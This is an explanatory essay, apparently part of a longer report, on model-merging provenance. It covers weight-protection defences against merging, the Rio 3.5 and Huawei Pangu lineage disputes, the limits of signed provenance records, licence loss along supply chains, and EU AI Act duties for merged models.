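Li and colleagues' method, MergeBarrier, rewrites two parts of each block. In attention, the model multiplies two sets of weights together, the query weights and the key weights. MergeBarrier multiplies both sets by the same orthogonal matrix P, which cancels out:

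$$(W_q P)(W_k P)^{\top} = W_q P P^{\top} W_k^{\top} = W_q W_k^{\top}$$

The simplest case is a change of sign. A query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 multiply to 6, and so do −2 and −3. But averaging the two versions makes both weights zero, so their product is also zero. MergeBarrier chooses P to push the average as far from a working model as it can without reversing every sign, because reversing them all would expose the original weights.

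In the feed-forward part of the model, hidden units apply a fixed curve to their inputs. MergeBarrier replaces this curve with a polynomial that closely matches it over the range seen in training, and multiplies the polynomial's coefficients into the output weights. The file contains only these products, so another model has no matching weights to average with them. The approximation needs extra computation, though Li and colleagues say most of it can run in parallel.

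The tests used three fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B. When WizardMath was merged with the general model WizardLM by task arithmetic, the merged model scored 62.17% on GSM8K without protection and zero with it. Across all merges, including those using TIES and DARE, no protected skill scored above 14%. Protection lowered the score of WizardMath on its own only from 58.76% to 57.88%, and it barely changed the other two models' scores. Protecting only the attention layers worked much better than protecting only the feed-forward layers, but neither was nearly as effective as the full method.

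MergeGuard, the method in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, modifies a fine-tuned model in two stages. The first retrains it with a penalty on large weights, which spreads the learned skill over many small changes instead of a few big ones. The second leaves the most important layers unchanged and, in the others, subtracts the task vector (the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights) from selected weights. At the paper's default setting, this returns those weights exactly to the base model's values. The model still works because the rest of the network holds enough of the skill. According to the paper, when the protected model is merged with another, what remains of its task vector is diluted and no longer lines up with the other model's task vector.

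The MergeGuard paper reports that its method cuts merged accuracy by up to 90%, while the protected model loses less than 1.5%. The 90% figure describes the best cases. For an image classifier merged by task arithmetic, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.9% to 11.35%, and Mistral-7B's GSM8K score fell from 75.7% to zero. But when the researchers used TIES to merge an image model trained to recognise scenes, accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 70.77%. The 1.5% figure doesn't match the paper's own results, in which the protected image models lost 4.1 points on cars and 4.35 on satellite images, and an average of about 1.8 points over eight datasets.

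Trap² takes a more general approach. Jang, Kim and colleagues present it in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026). Merging usually multiplies a component's change by a mixing weight, so they train the change to work only at full size. If the base is W₀, the change is ΔW and the scale is s, the model that matters is

$$W_0 + s\,\Delta W$$

Trap² trains the model to keep its loss low at s = 1 and raise it at other scales. Anyone using the model as intended stays at s = 1 and shouldn't notice a difference. MergePrint evaluates the same kind of scaled-down model, but does so to make a behaviour survive dilution. Since Trap² doesn't depend on the structure of attention, it also works for other architectures and for adapters, the small add-ons that developers often publish instead of a full model. Rescaling is a common proxy for merging, but it is only a proxy.

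These defences also have to work against attackers who know about them. PaRaMS is an older defence that rearranges and rescales weights. In MergeGuard's tests, image models protected by PaRaMS lost 31 points on average when merged. But when Li and colleagues tested it on language models against an attacker who understood it, it reduced merged accuracy by less than 2%. MergeGuard did better against two informed attackers, who raised average merged accuracy from 40% to 52% and 65%. The base model scores 65% without any fine-tuning, so even the more successful attacker repaired the damage without gaining the protected skill. However, the developers of each defence ran these tests themselves, and other attackers may find methods they didn't try.

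None of these methods stops a launderer from uploading the protected model whole under a new name.

### The cost to legitimate reuse

Protection that makes a model break in every merge works the same way whether or not the merge is licensed, so it also stops a hobbyist who credits all the components and a hospital that has the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues describe the freedom to use and adapt open models without central control as key to the models' benefits, because it spreads power and lets more people do research, though it also makes the risks harder to manage.

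The developers of these defences reply that the defences protect sharing. Jang and colleagues describe a "governance gap" in which people can combine released weights into mixtures that bypass licence terms or safety training. They argue that a barrier lets a provider publish a useful component while discouraging combinations it didn't authorise. A developer who would otherwise keep the weights private might then release them, and could still give trusted partners an unprotected copy.

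This reply is strongest for models whose licences already restrict changes. CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, which Li and colleagues use as their example, forbids sharing modified versions, so a barrier takes little away from anyone who hoped to publish a merge. But it also allows private, non-commercial modifications, which the barrier would spoil too. For a model under a permissive licence, a barrier would take away a use that the developer had explicitly allowed. A mark would be better in that case because honest users could still merge the model.

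## Can an undisclosed merge be proved? The Rio 3.5 and Pangu disputes

In June 2026, a Chinese laboratory accused the city of Rio de Janeiro of releasing a merge of two open models as its own work. The accusers had no complete provenance record, but all three sets of weights were public, so they could run the subtraction test. The city's IT company soon admitted the merge. A year earlier, an anonymous group had made a similar accusation about Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model, based on a general similarity score. Huawei denied the claim.

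### The release of Rio 3.5

IplanRIO is the municipal IT company of Rio de Janeiro. In April 2026, the city presented a family of six models that IplanRIO had built from Alibaba's Qwen, and the first generation cost R$500,000 to develop, according to Exame's *Prefeitura do Rio lança IA própria e supera modelos abertos* (2026). Its successor, Rio 3.5 Open 397B, appeared on Hugging Face in June under the permissive MIT licence. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with many sub-networks, called experts, and it uses only a few for each token, so about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights are active at a time.

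IplanRIO's first model card seems to survive in Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, a copy that another user uploaded. In it, IplanRIO described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", listed Qwen as the base model and thanked the Qwen team, but didn't mention Nex-N2-Pro, a model from the laboratory Nex-AGI at the Shanghai Innovation Institute. According to Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro*, that model is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the model IplanRIO credited.

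On 14 June, 00INDEX posted an issue in Nex-AGI's GitHub repository titled *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen*, accusing IplanRIO of merging Nex-N2_pro and Qwen weight by weight. *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) quotes the opening of the issue, including the claim that "we find no evidence of any training of their own".

IplanRIO changed the card about an hour later, according to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a programmer's account of the dispute. The new card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, lists both Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen as components. In it, IplanRIO apologised and said it had uploaded the wrong model. The edit history shows that IplanRIO removed a picture of the benchmark results and many of the weight files, which had been numbered from 1 to 97.

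By then other people had copies. The Manusagents upload kept the first card, and its model tree still lists Qwen as the only parent. The user tarruda, who converted Rio 3.5 to the GGUF format, named both components in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF* but said they hadn't verified the blend. So people looking for the model could find different accounts of its origin, depending on which copy they came across.

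### What the model called itself

Nex-AGI offered two lines of evidence in the issue. One was the model's answers to questions about its identity. Rio 3.5 had a built-in system prompt, text placed before every conversation, that began "You are Rio". Nex-AGI removed this prompt and asked 120 such questions. AkitaOnRails reports that 95 of the answers (79.2%) included "Nex", 88 (73.3%) included "Nex-AGI", and none included "Rio". According to the issue, the model also repeated Nex-AGI's description of itself word for word.

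This result is hard to explain unless Nex's model influenced Rio 3.5 somehow, but it doesn't show that anybody copied weights. A model trained on conversations with Nex-N2-Pro could learn to call itself Nex. Models also sometimes claim to be other companies' products because their training data contains those products' answers. The test does establish that IplanRIO had not successfully taught this version of the model to call itself Rio without the prompt. If the model had used that name even 2.5% of the time, the chance of getting no such answer in 120 tries would be about 5%.

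IplanRIO's own benchmark scores are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The table compares the scores for Rio and Qwen on the first card with those Nex-AGI reported for Nex-N2-Pro, partly on its model card and partly in a discussion about the smaller *Nex-N2-mini*.

| Test | Qwen 3.5 397B | Rio 3.5 | Nex-N2-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
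| SWE-Bench Pro | 50.9 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Apex | 9.4 | 29.2 | 36.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.4 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| IFEval | 92.6 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| GDPval | 1200 | 1533 | 1585 |

Rio 3.5 falls between the other two on every test except GPQA Diamond, where it is 0.2 points above Nex. A merge would often produce this pattern, but so could an independent fine-tune that was slightly worse than Nex's. The developers ran the tests themselves, perhaps under different conditions. Rio's results also depend on SwiReasoning, which changes how a model reasons at run time and requires no training. Exame quotes a project member's figures for one mathematics test: 80.9 for Qwen, 84.5 after IplanRIO's additional training, and 89.5 with SwiReasoning switched on. If the published file was a plain merge, any gain over Qwen without SwiReasoning came from Nex-AGI's training.

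### What the weights showed

The other line of evidence comes from the subtraction test. Nex-AGI subtracted Qwen from both Rio 3.5 and Nex-N2-Pro, then estimated the cosine and Nex's mixing weight α separately for different parts of the network. The first two columns of numbers below come from the issue, as AkitaOnRails quotes it, and the other two follow from them.

| Part of the network | Estimated α | Cosine | Length of residual, relative to the whole change | Largest possible third component |
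|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 | 12% | 0.07 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 | 13% | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Linear-attention projections | 0.586 | 0.984 | 18% | 0.11 |

The residual is √(1 − cosine²), by Pythagoras. For the experts, this is √(1 − 0.993²), or about 0.12. The last column gives the mixing weight a hidden third model would need to produce the whole residual by itself, if its task vector were perpendicular to Nex's and the same length.

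The cosines are very strong evidence that the published file contained a large share of Nex-N2-Pro. Squaring them shows that a scaled-down copy of Nex's changes accounts for 97% to 99% of the squared difference between Rio and Qwen. The issue describes the match as holding "to thousands of standard deviations", which fits these numbers, since two random lists of ten million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, and 0.99 is about 3,000 times that.

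The scores of other Qwen fine-tunes matter more than the chance level, though, and Nex-AGI says it could not explain any of the ones it tried as such a blend. Nex-AGI was also right to subtract Qwen, since Qwen is the base of Nex-N2-Pro.

Since Nex-N2-Pro was trained from Qwen, the merge has a simpler description. Adding 0.4 of Qwen to 0.6 of a Qwen fine-tune only turns that fine-tune down:

$$0.6\,N + 0.4\,Q = Q + 0.6\,(N - Q)$$

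Apart from whatever the residual contains, this file therefore differed from ordinary Qwen only by Nex-AGI's changes, applied at a little over half strength. AkitaOnRails's programming test gives an idea of how much those changes improved Qwen, which scored 42 out of 100 while Nex-N2-Pro scored 83. The test didn't include Rio 3.5.

### Why the estimates aren't exactly 0.6

On X, Nex-AGI called the recipe "exact" and gave it as 0.6 Nex and 0.4 Qwen. The fits round to 0.6 but don't quite support an exact 0.6, because Nex-AGI reports the experts' α as 0.571 ± 0.0016. If ±0.0016 is the spread among tensors, the gap between 0.571 and 0.6 is about 18 times that spread, so chance variation doesn't explain it.

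IplanRIO may have used a mixing weight close to 0.57, or different mixing weights for different parts of the network. Rounding could also have shifted the estimate. Suppose Nex and Qwen differ at one parameter by two steps, where a step is the smallest difference the number format can store there. A merge with α = 0.6 should move the parameter 1.2 steps away from Qwen's value, but the file can store only whole steps, so it moves one and α looks like 0.5. If the models differ by one step, the parameter should move 0.6 of a step, which rounds up to one, so α looks like 1. Averaged over billions of parameters, these errors could put the estimate above or below 0.6, depending on how large Nex-AGI's changes were.

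Rounding to bfloat16 could explain the whole residual too, if the merge changed the weights by around 1%, which is plausible for a fine-tune of a large model. But the cosines alone don't rule out a small third component or a short period of training after the merge, so it is fair to summarize such a fit as "no evidence of training" but not as "no training".

A tester could check the recipe by repeating the merge: averaging the public Nex and Qwen files at 0.6 and 0.4, saving the result in the same format, and running the fit on the new file. If the fit again gave 0.571 and 0.993 for the experts, the recipe would be right and the residual would very probably be rounding. If it gave 0.600, the tester could try other mixing weights until the estimates matched, and then examine any remaining residual.

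No one is known to have independently repeated Nex-AGI's tensor analysis. AkitaOnRails judged the evidence strong but did not redo the calculation. VietTimes' *"Ngựa ô AI" toàn cầu gục ngã chỉ sau một đêm*, relying on a Chinese report, says that a Hugging Face researcher used an AI tool to analyse a code repository and also concluded that Rio 3.5 was very probably a merge of these two models. This supports the accusation, but the researcher doesn't seem to have tested the weights. The numbers in the table therefore come only from Nex-AGI, the company making the complaint, although anyone with the files can check them.

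This matters less for the main question because IplanRIO confirmed that it had merged Nex-N2-Pro with Qwen. Its admission also establishes which model was derived from which, which the subtraction test can't do alone. It doesn't confirm the exact mixing weights or rule out other changes.

### IplanRIO's explanation

IplanRIO told the Brazilian technology site TecMundo that the merge was meant to be an intermediate stage. *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. The company said its schedule called for further training after the merge by on-policy distillation, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. It said an operational failure led it to publish test files too early, in place of the final version. It also said it chose merging because the method was cheap and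 suited a city with limited funds.

This explanation is plausible. Merging two models and then training the result is a sensible way to work, and someone handling several 800-gigabyte versions of one model could easily upload the wrong one. Nex-AGI's analysis can't refute the explanation, because testing the uploaded file provides no information about another file that IplanRIO may have kept.

However, the wrong upload explains the weights better than it explains the model card. IplanRIO's final model would also have descended from Nex-N2-Pro, so an accurate card for that model would have named Nex too. Gonçalves reports that the company attributed the missing credit to human error. That may well be true, but it is a second mistake, separate from the upload, and both made the model look more like IplanRIO's own work. AkitaOnRails finds it hard to accept the episode as a mere operational slip,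 but allows that it could have been one.

IplanRIO's obvious way to support its explanation was to publish the distilled model. On the changed card, it promised to upload the model "as soon as possible". A copy of the page from 20 June still includes that promise, and no release has come to light since. The upload shouldn't take long, since a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send 807 gigabytes in about two hours. IplanRIO may have had other reasons to wait, such as the attention a second release would attract. But until the model appears, nobody outside the company can tell how much training IplanRIO did, or whether it had finished the distilled model when it published the merge.

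If the distilled model appears, testers can repeat the fit. Training would have moved the weights away from the line between Nex and Qwen, lowering the cosine by an amount that depends on how far they moved. A lower cosine would show that training had taken place, but not that it happened before 14 June. To prove the date, IplanRIO would need dated evidence, such as a transparency log entry or saved training records that an outsider could examine.

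### Apache components under an MIT label

Nex-AGI's complaint was about credit. Nobody in the dispute argued that IplanRIO needed permission to merge the models. Both models carry the Apache-2.0 licence, and IplanRIO stressed in its statement that this allows anyone to modify and redistribute them, including commercially.

Apache-2.0 does impose conditions on people who pass the work on. As AkitaOnRails summarises them, they must:

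- give recipients a copy of the licence
- mark the files they changed with prominent notices
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices
- include the contents of the original's NOTICE file, if it has one

IplanRIO labelled the whole model as MIT-licensed. It could choose that licence for its own additions, but the Apache conditions still apply to the parts that belong to Nex-AGI and Alibaba. Thanking the Qwen team on the card was useful, but it didn't supply the required licence and notices. A company that downloaded Rio 3.5 and read only the label would not have learned that the Apache conditions also applied, and could have passed the mistake on to its own customers.

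It is uncertain how serious this was legally, because that depends on what the repository contained besides the card and whether the components had notices to preserve. How open-source licences apply to model weights is also unsettled. If a court decided that copyright doesn't protect weights, it would be unclear what the licence conditions attach to. In any case, a publisher can correct this in a few minutes by adding a licence file and two names.

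Nex-AGI had faced a milder version of the same complaint. In the discussion about its smaller model, a user called the card deceptive because the only mention of Qwen was two-thirds of the way down and the model tree didn't show the model as a fine-tune. Nex-AGI replied that it had never meant to hide anything, and another user pointed out that the mention was beside the benchmark results, where most people look first. Mentioning a parent only in the card's text is quite different from omitting it, but software that reads only the model tree would miss Nex's parent, just as it would have missed Nex in the first Rio card.

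### What an audit costs at this scale

The Rio 3.5 checkpoint takes up about 807 gigabytes in 97 files, according to Exame. A test of the accusation needs Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen as well, which have the same architecture and should be about the same size, so the total is roughly 2.4 terabytes. These are the estimated download times for different amounts of data:

| What the tester downloads | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
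|---|---|---|---|
| One average-sized file from each model | 25 GB | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| All three models | 2.4 TB | 54 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 100 candidate models of this size | 81 TB | 75 days | 7.5 days |

The calculation is small by comparison. For each weight, the computer does two subtractions and three multiplications and adds the results to running totals, or around three trillion operations for the whole model. An ordinary processor can do that in a few minutes if the disk supplies the data fast enough. If a rented machine costs $2 an hour and disk space costs ten cents per gigabyte per month, a full day would cost about $56, excluding any download charges. These prices are illustrative, but the audit clearly costs far less than training.

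The tester doesn't need to run the model either. AkitaOnRails says Rio 3.5 was too big to test on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. That is an obstacle to the identity questions, which need the whole model to be available at once, and IplanRIO's instructions divide it among eight processors. The subtraction test can read the files one tensor, or even part of a tensor, at a time, so the same computer would have had more than enough memory, though it would have needed a large disk.

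A tester can run a spot check with little downloading by using the safetensors headers to locate a few corresponding tensors in each model and fetching only those. A cosine similarity of 0.99 in a dozen tensors from different layers would be good grounds for an accusation. The check wouldn't rule out merging in the untested tensors, since a publisher could have merged another model into only some layers.

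Finding the right candidates is likely to take the most work. Nex-AGI recognised its own model and needed only one comparison. A platform with no suspect in mind would have had to compare Rio 3.5 with every public fine-tune of that Qwen model. There can't be very many, because few organisations can afford to train a model with 397 billion weights.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, at the end of June 2025. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which claimed that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch. The paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Huawei had probably "upcycled" the Qwen model, meaning that it had expanded Qwen into a larger model and continued training it.

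The statistic behind the 0.927 is much cruder than the one Nex-AGI used. HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix in every layer, which measures how widely the weights are spread. This gives each kind of matrix a list with one number per layer, or 48 numbers for Qwen2.5-14B. HonestAGI then calculated how closely Pangu's lists followed Qwen's.

Unrelated models can easily score high on this test. Suppose that the standard deviations in four layers are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in one model, and 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06 in another. The correlation is 0.99, although the lists have only a steady rise in common. Developers who use similar architectures and training methods may well get similar curves. The standard deviation also ignores where each weight is, so shuffling the weights within every attention matrix would wreck the model but leave the score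 unchanged.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on 5 July. According to Reuters, it said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Pangu's developers also disputed the method, which gave correlations above 0.8 when they applied it to other pairs of models, including some with Baichuan2-13B, a model from a different Chinese company. Huawei had an interest in that result, but anyone could repeat the calculation on public weights. The objection is sound, because a score of 0.927 is weak evidence that one model was derived from another if models with no known connection score nearly as high.

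Both accusers used weights that anyone could download and reported a number above 0.9, but Nex-AGI made a more specific prediction. It named two files and a rule for combining them, which together give an expected value for every weight in Rio 3.5. A wrong guess about the components would have produced a poor fit, or different values of α in different tensors. HonestAGI predicted only that some short lists would rise and fall together, which also happens when two teams build models in similar ways. Similar methods give no reason to expect one model's changes to be a scaled-down copy of another's throughout the network.

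HonestAGI could not have used Nex-AGI's test, because a tester can write down the rule for a plain merge but not for upcycling followed by long training. It therefore had no exact prediction to compare with Pangu's weights. A better test would have compared the weights position by position wherever the matrices had the same shape, or used a fingerprint that survives reordering, and would have scored many independently trained models the same way. Thakur and Khoury's method still identified CodeLlama as a relative of Llama-2 after heavy further training. An equally clear match between Pangu and Qwen would have been much harder for Huawei to dismiss. A score near zero would have counted in Huawei's favour, though it couldn't have ruled out a shared origin whose traces later training had erased.

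## Can a provenance record be believed when its author has reason to lie?

On Rio 3.5's first model card, IplanRIO credited Qwen but left out Nex-N2-Pro. If the company had signed that card together with the weights, the signature would have been valid. Checking it would have confirmed that IplanRIO had published the card with those files, but would not have revealed that the card omitted Nex-N2-Pro.

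### What a signature leaves unproved

A signing program treats a provenance record as a string of bytes, so it signs a false list of components just as it signs a true one. A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether the merge contains the listed components or includes unlisted ones.

The main difficulty is verifying that a merge contains only the checkpoints its record lists. If a publisher merges checkpoints A, B and C but lists only A and B, each entry is true, and an auditor can confirm that A and B are present and still miss C. Entering the record in a transparency log doesn't fix the omission, because the record was already false when it was logged.

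Quantizing a model also changes its weight files, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches them. Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized GGUF copy that somebody else made. The person who converted the model can sign the new copy, but that signature identifies only the converter. To link the copy to the original, the converter would have to include the original signed record and the hashes of the files used in the conversion, so that others could repeat it. If the converter doesn't do this, the recipient gets either no record or unsigned text that anyone could have edited.

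### How records fare in practice

Nobody seems to have measured how often publishers of merges give false component lists. There is better evidence on licence labels, which each publisher also has to pass on to the next.

*Don't Trust the Label* traces 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. The study took the links between datasets and models from Hugging Face's metadata, searched GitHub for code that used the models, and sorted the licences by what they require of users. At least one artifact has an unknown licence in 62.3% of the chains. Among the chains whose dataset has no known licence, 88.8% have a definite licence for the model trained on it.

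Known licences often disappear too. Of the 87,639 chains whose three artifacts all have known licences, 37.5% lose at least one category of licence. Permissive licences reach the application 95.1% of the time, but every category that imposes obligations does so less than 7% of the time. Share-alike licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms, reach the application in only 739 of 15,678 chains.

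These percentages count chains, so a few popular artifacts have a large effect. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 declares 21 training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it, so it could account for as many as 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. Nine of its datasets have no declared licence. The "unknown" category also includes labels such as "other", which some publishers use for a custom licence, so 62.3% may be too high. The sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and their publishers could be more or less careful than average.

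Little of this requires lying. The researchers think developers who can't satisfy an upstream licence often choose a permissive label or drop the licence altogether. They cite an earlier audit in which over 96% of permissively labelled artifacts lacked the full licence text that their licences require. This omission is so common that a missing licence file is hardly evidence of dishonesty.

Developers who document their work thoroughly also leave gaps. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, researchers ran ModSleuth on four releases with unusually extensive public documentation: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a separate AI check could confirm from the cited sources, while the best general-purpose AI system they tried found 314. The researchers had first tried to trace dependencies by hand, but after many hours on a single model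 they still didn't have a reasonably complete dependency graph.

SmolLM3 shows how a dependency can get lost. Its model card lists the dataset FineMath. A classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct helped select FineMath's web pages, but the card doesn't name Llama. Each step was public on a different page, so the omission looks like a failure to connect existing documentation.

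Someone who runs a merge has less excuse for not knowing what went into the model. In a wider count of 1,654 confirmed dependencies, only 28 involved one model's weights coming directly from another's. The rest involved training data, evaluation or borrowed methods, which can run through dozens of earlier projects. A merge takes a handful of files, and the user has to name them before the program will run. The user is therefore much less likely to be unaware of the inputs, though they could easily forget to list them on the model card.

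ModSleuth can find contradictions between a paper, a model card and the code, but it checks only what developers have published, so it would not catch a publisher who tells the same lie in all three.

A true record is also of little use if nobody reads it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for instance because their files can run hidden code when a program loads them. They used the parents that publishers had declared to find 419 fine-tuned descendants of 136 flagged models. The database had also flagged 43 of these descendants. The true number of descendants is higher if any publisher left out a flagged parent.

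Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that use flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Their method finds common patterns, so it could miss a rare check, and some companies may vet models before the code runs. Still, a signature can't protect an application that never checks it. The flagged threats also differ from a bad component in a merge, because merging combines the models' weights and normally leaves behind any code hidden in their files.

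### When a missing record is a warning

An omission is weak evidence of laundering because honest publishers often leave things out too. Suppose 1% of merges are laundered, launderers omit a component 90% of the time, and honest publishers forget one 30% of the time. Then only 2.9% of incomplete records come from launderers. If merging software wrote the list of components automatically and honest omissions fell to 2%, that share would rise to 31%. These rates are invented, but they show why a platform would have to make complete records easy to produce before it could treat an incomplete one as suspicious.

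Other signs separate deceit from carelessness better. A false claim that a model was "trained from scratch" is stronger evidence of deceit than a missing parent, which the publisher may have forgotten to name. Deceit is also more likely if the mistakes all favour the publisher, or if the publisher deletes questions about them instead of correcting the record.

Hugging Face could refuse to list a merge without a complete record, or show a warning beside it. It could also check the records, since it already has the public files. About 44,000 repositories account for nearly all of its downloads. Even if all of them were merges of two 7B models, checking them would require reading about 1.85 petabytes. One machine reading a gigabyte per second could do that in about three weeks. Many of the files are larger than this assumes, but few of the repositories are likely to be merges.

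A requirement like this would mostly improve the records of honest people. A launderer can fill in the form with a false list, or upload the model to a site without a form. So the platform would catch a determined launderer only if it also tested the claims in the form.

### Checking the record against the weights

When every listed component is public, rerunning the merge will normally reveal whether any were left out. A publisher with something to hide is therefore better off claiming that one component is private, because there is always some possible private model that would make the recipe produce the published weights.

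The auditor can still work out what that private model would have to be. Suppose the truth is R = 0.6A + 0.4C, where C is a public model that the platform has banned. The publisher lists A with a share of 0.6 and "our private model" with a share of 0.4. Solving for the private model gives C, apart from rounding errors, and a comparison with known models will find it. Lying about the shares doesn't help much. If the publisher claims half and half, the auditor gets

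$$\frac{R - 0.5A}{0.5} = 0.2A + 0.8C$$

which is still mostly C. The method gets worse as the hidden share shrinks, because dividing by the share magnifies the rounding errors. At 0.4 they grow by a factor of 2.5, and at 0.05 by a factor of 20. It also fails if nobody but the publisher has a copy of C or a close relative of it.

A publisher can also avoid the rerun by denying that there was a merge. IplanRIO's first card described Rio 3.5 as post-trained from Qwen, so it contained no merge recipe to repeat. An auditor can't usually reproduce a training run exactly, which leaves the lineage tests, and those work only if the auditor compares the model with the right candidate. Casper and colleagues point to proof-of-training methods, which let a developer demonstrate that a model came from a specified training process. The developer typically has to save evidence during the run, such as intermediate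 checkpoints, so that a verifier can repeat parts of the training. A publisher who never trained the model would have trouble producing that evidence. But many honest developers won't have kept it either, so its absence proves little unless buyers start asking for it in advance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks and safeguards, lists identifying behaviours, patterns in the weights and methods for inferring a model's heritage as ways to track models after release. It cautions that making identifying marks more resistant to later changes is still an open problem, and that heritage inference is still under development. Its example of a heritage question concerns fine-tuning and distillation and does not mention merging.

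All of these tests concern weights. A publisher can lie about training data, or about models used only to filter it, with less risk of being caught, because these leave little or no trace in the parameters. A merge record that lists only the component models avoids this problem, but the components' own records still have it.

### Having someone else run the merge

The publisher's honesty matters less if someone else does the merging. A platform or an independent laboratory could take the recipe and the input files, compute the merge, and sign a statement listing the hashes of the inputs and the output. Recipients would then have to trust the laboratory, which is identifiable and has other customers, instead of the publisher, who could remain anonymous.

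This also works with private components if the laboratory can see them. It could keep the file confidential and publish only its hash. The laboratory would then know which file went into the merge, but not where it came from. A launderer could merge two models beforehand and submit the result as a single private component, and the signed statement would still be accurate. The laboratory should therefore compare private components with known models before it signs, and say in the statement whether it did.

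Such a service is voluntary, and a launderer has good reason to avoid it. It would be most useful to buyers who can require its use.

### Making the signer answer for a lie

A signature makes it easier to hold an author responsible for a lie. A publisher caught with a false record can claim that somebody else edited it, but if the record was signed and logged, the publisher would have to argue that someone stole the key or got into the account.

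Accountability deters a company with customers from lying, but only if there is a fair chance that somebody will discover the lie. A €1 million penalty with a 1% chance of discovery costs the liar €10,000 on average, which may be much less than the cost of training a model. Accountability therefore depends on the tests of the weights and can't replace them.

Signing a provenance record does not deter a publisher who lies from a new account, because they have no reputation to lose and can abandon the account afterwards. A long-standing pseudonym is better, because its owner would lose followers and trust if caught. Even when the publisher is known, legal responsibility may be unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability for harmful modifications of open-weight models as an unresolved question for policymakers.

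Punishing false records could also lead honest authors to write vaguer ones. An author who writes only "a merge of several Qwen models" can hardly get it wrong, while one who lists revisions and mixing weights has many chances to make a mistake. A buyer or platform that wants precise records should accept prompt corrections and treat a vague record as worse than a precise one with an error.

The table shows how each response copes when a component is private or the publisher is anonymous.

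| Response | Private component | Anonymous publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the merge | Fails | Works |
| Compare the weights with known models | Works only if the component or a close relative is public | Works |
| Require a record on the platform | Weak, since "private model" fills the field | Weak, since a new account costs nothing |
| Have a third party run the merge | Verifies the merge but not the component's history | Works |
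| Hold the signer responsible | Works once somebody proves the lie | Fails |

### What EU law requires of someone who merges models

A false record is riskier for its author if the law requires a true one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

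Most people who merge models probably don't have these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

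A merge uses far less compute than the threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a 7B model on ten trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 1.4 × 10²³. Averaging two such models takes three operations per weight, or 2.1 × 10¹⁰ in total. The merge would need almost seven trillion times as many operations to reach the threshold.

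However, the guidelines do mention merging in an annex on counting computation. When a developer creates a model by merging weights, the computation that trained those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. This total is compared with a different threshold, 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for systemic risk. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and each of two fine-tunes took another 10²³. Counting the shared base once gives the merge a total of 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Counting it twice gives 1.62 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold even though neither component was. The annex doesn't cover shared bases, but counting once makes more sense because the base was only trained once.

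It is less clear whether the components' training should also count towards the one-third test. If it did, the two fine-tunes would add only 2 × 10²³ operations, far below a third of the base's total, so an ordinary merge of two fine-tunes would stay under the threshold unless the base's training were counted again.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so a merge that removed a powerful model's safeguards could arguably count as a significant change in systemic risk even if it used almost no computation. The European Commission doesn't seem to expect many such cases. In the FAQ, it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it ties to the one-third threshold. It also says the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

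Even a person who became a provider this way would have to document only their modification. For a merge, that should mean naming the other components, because they are the modification. But providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

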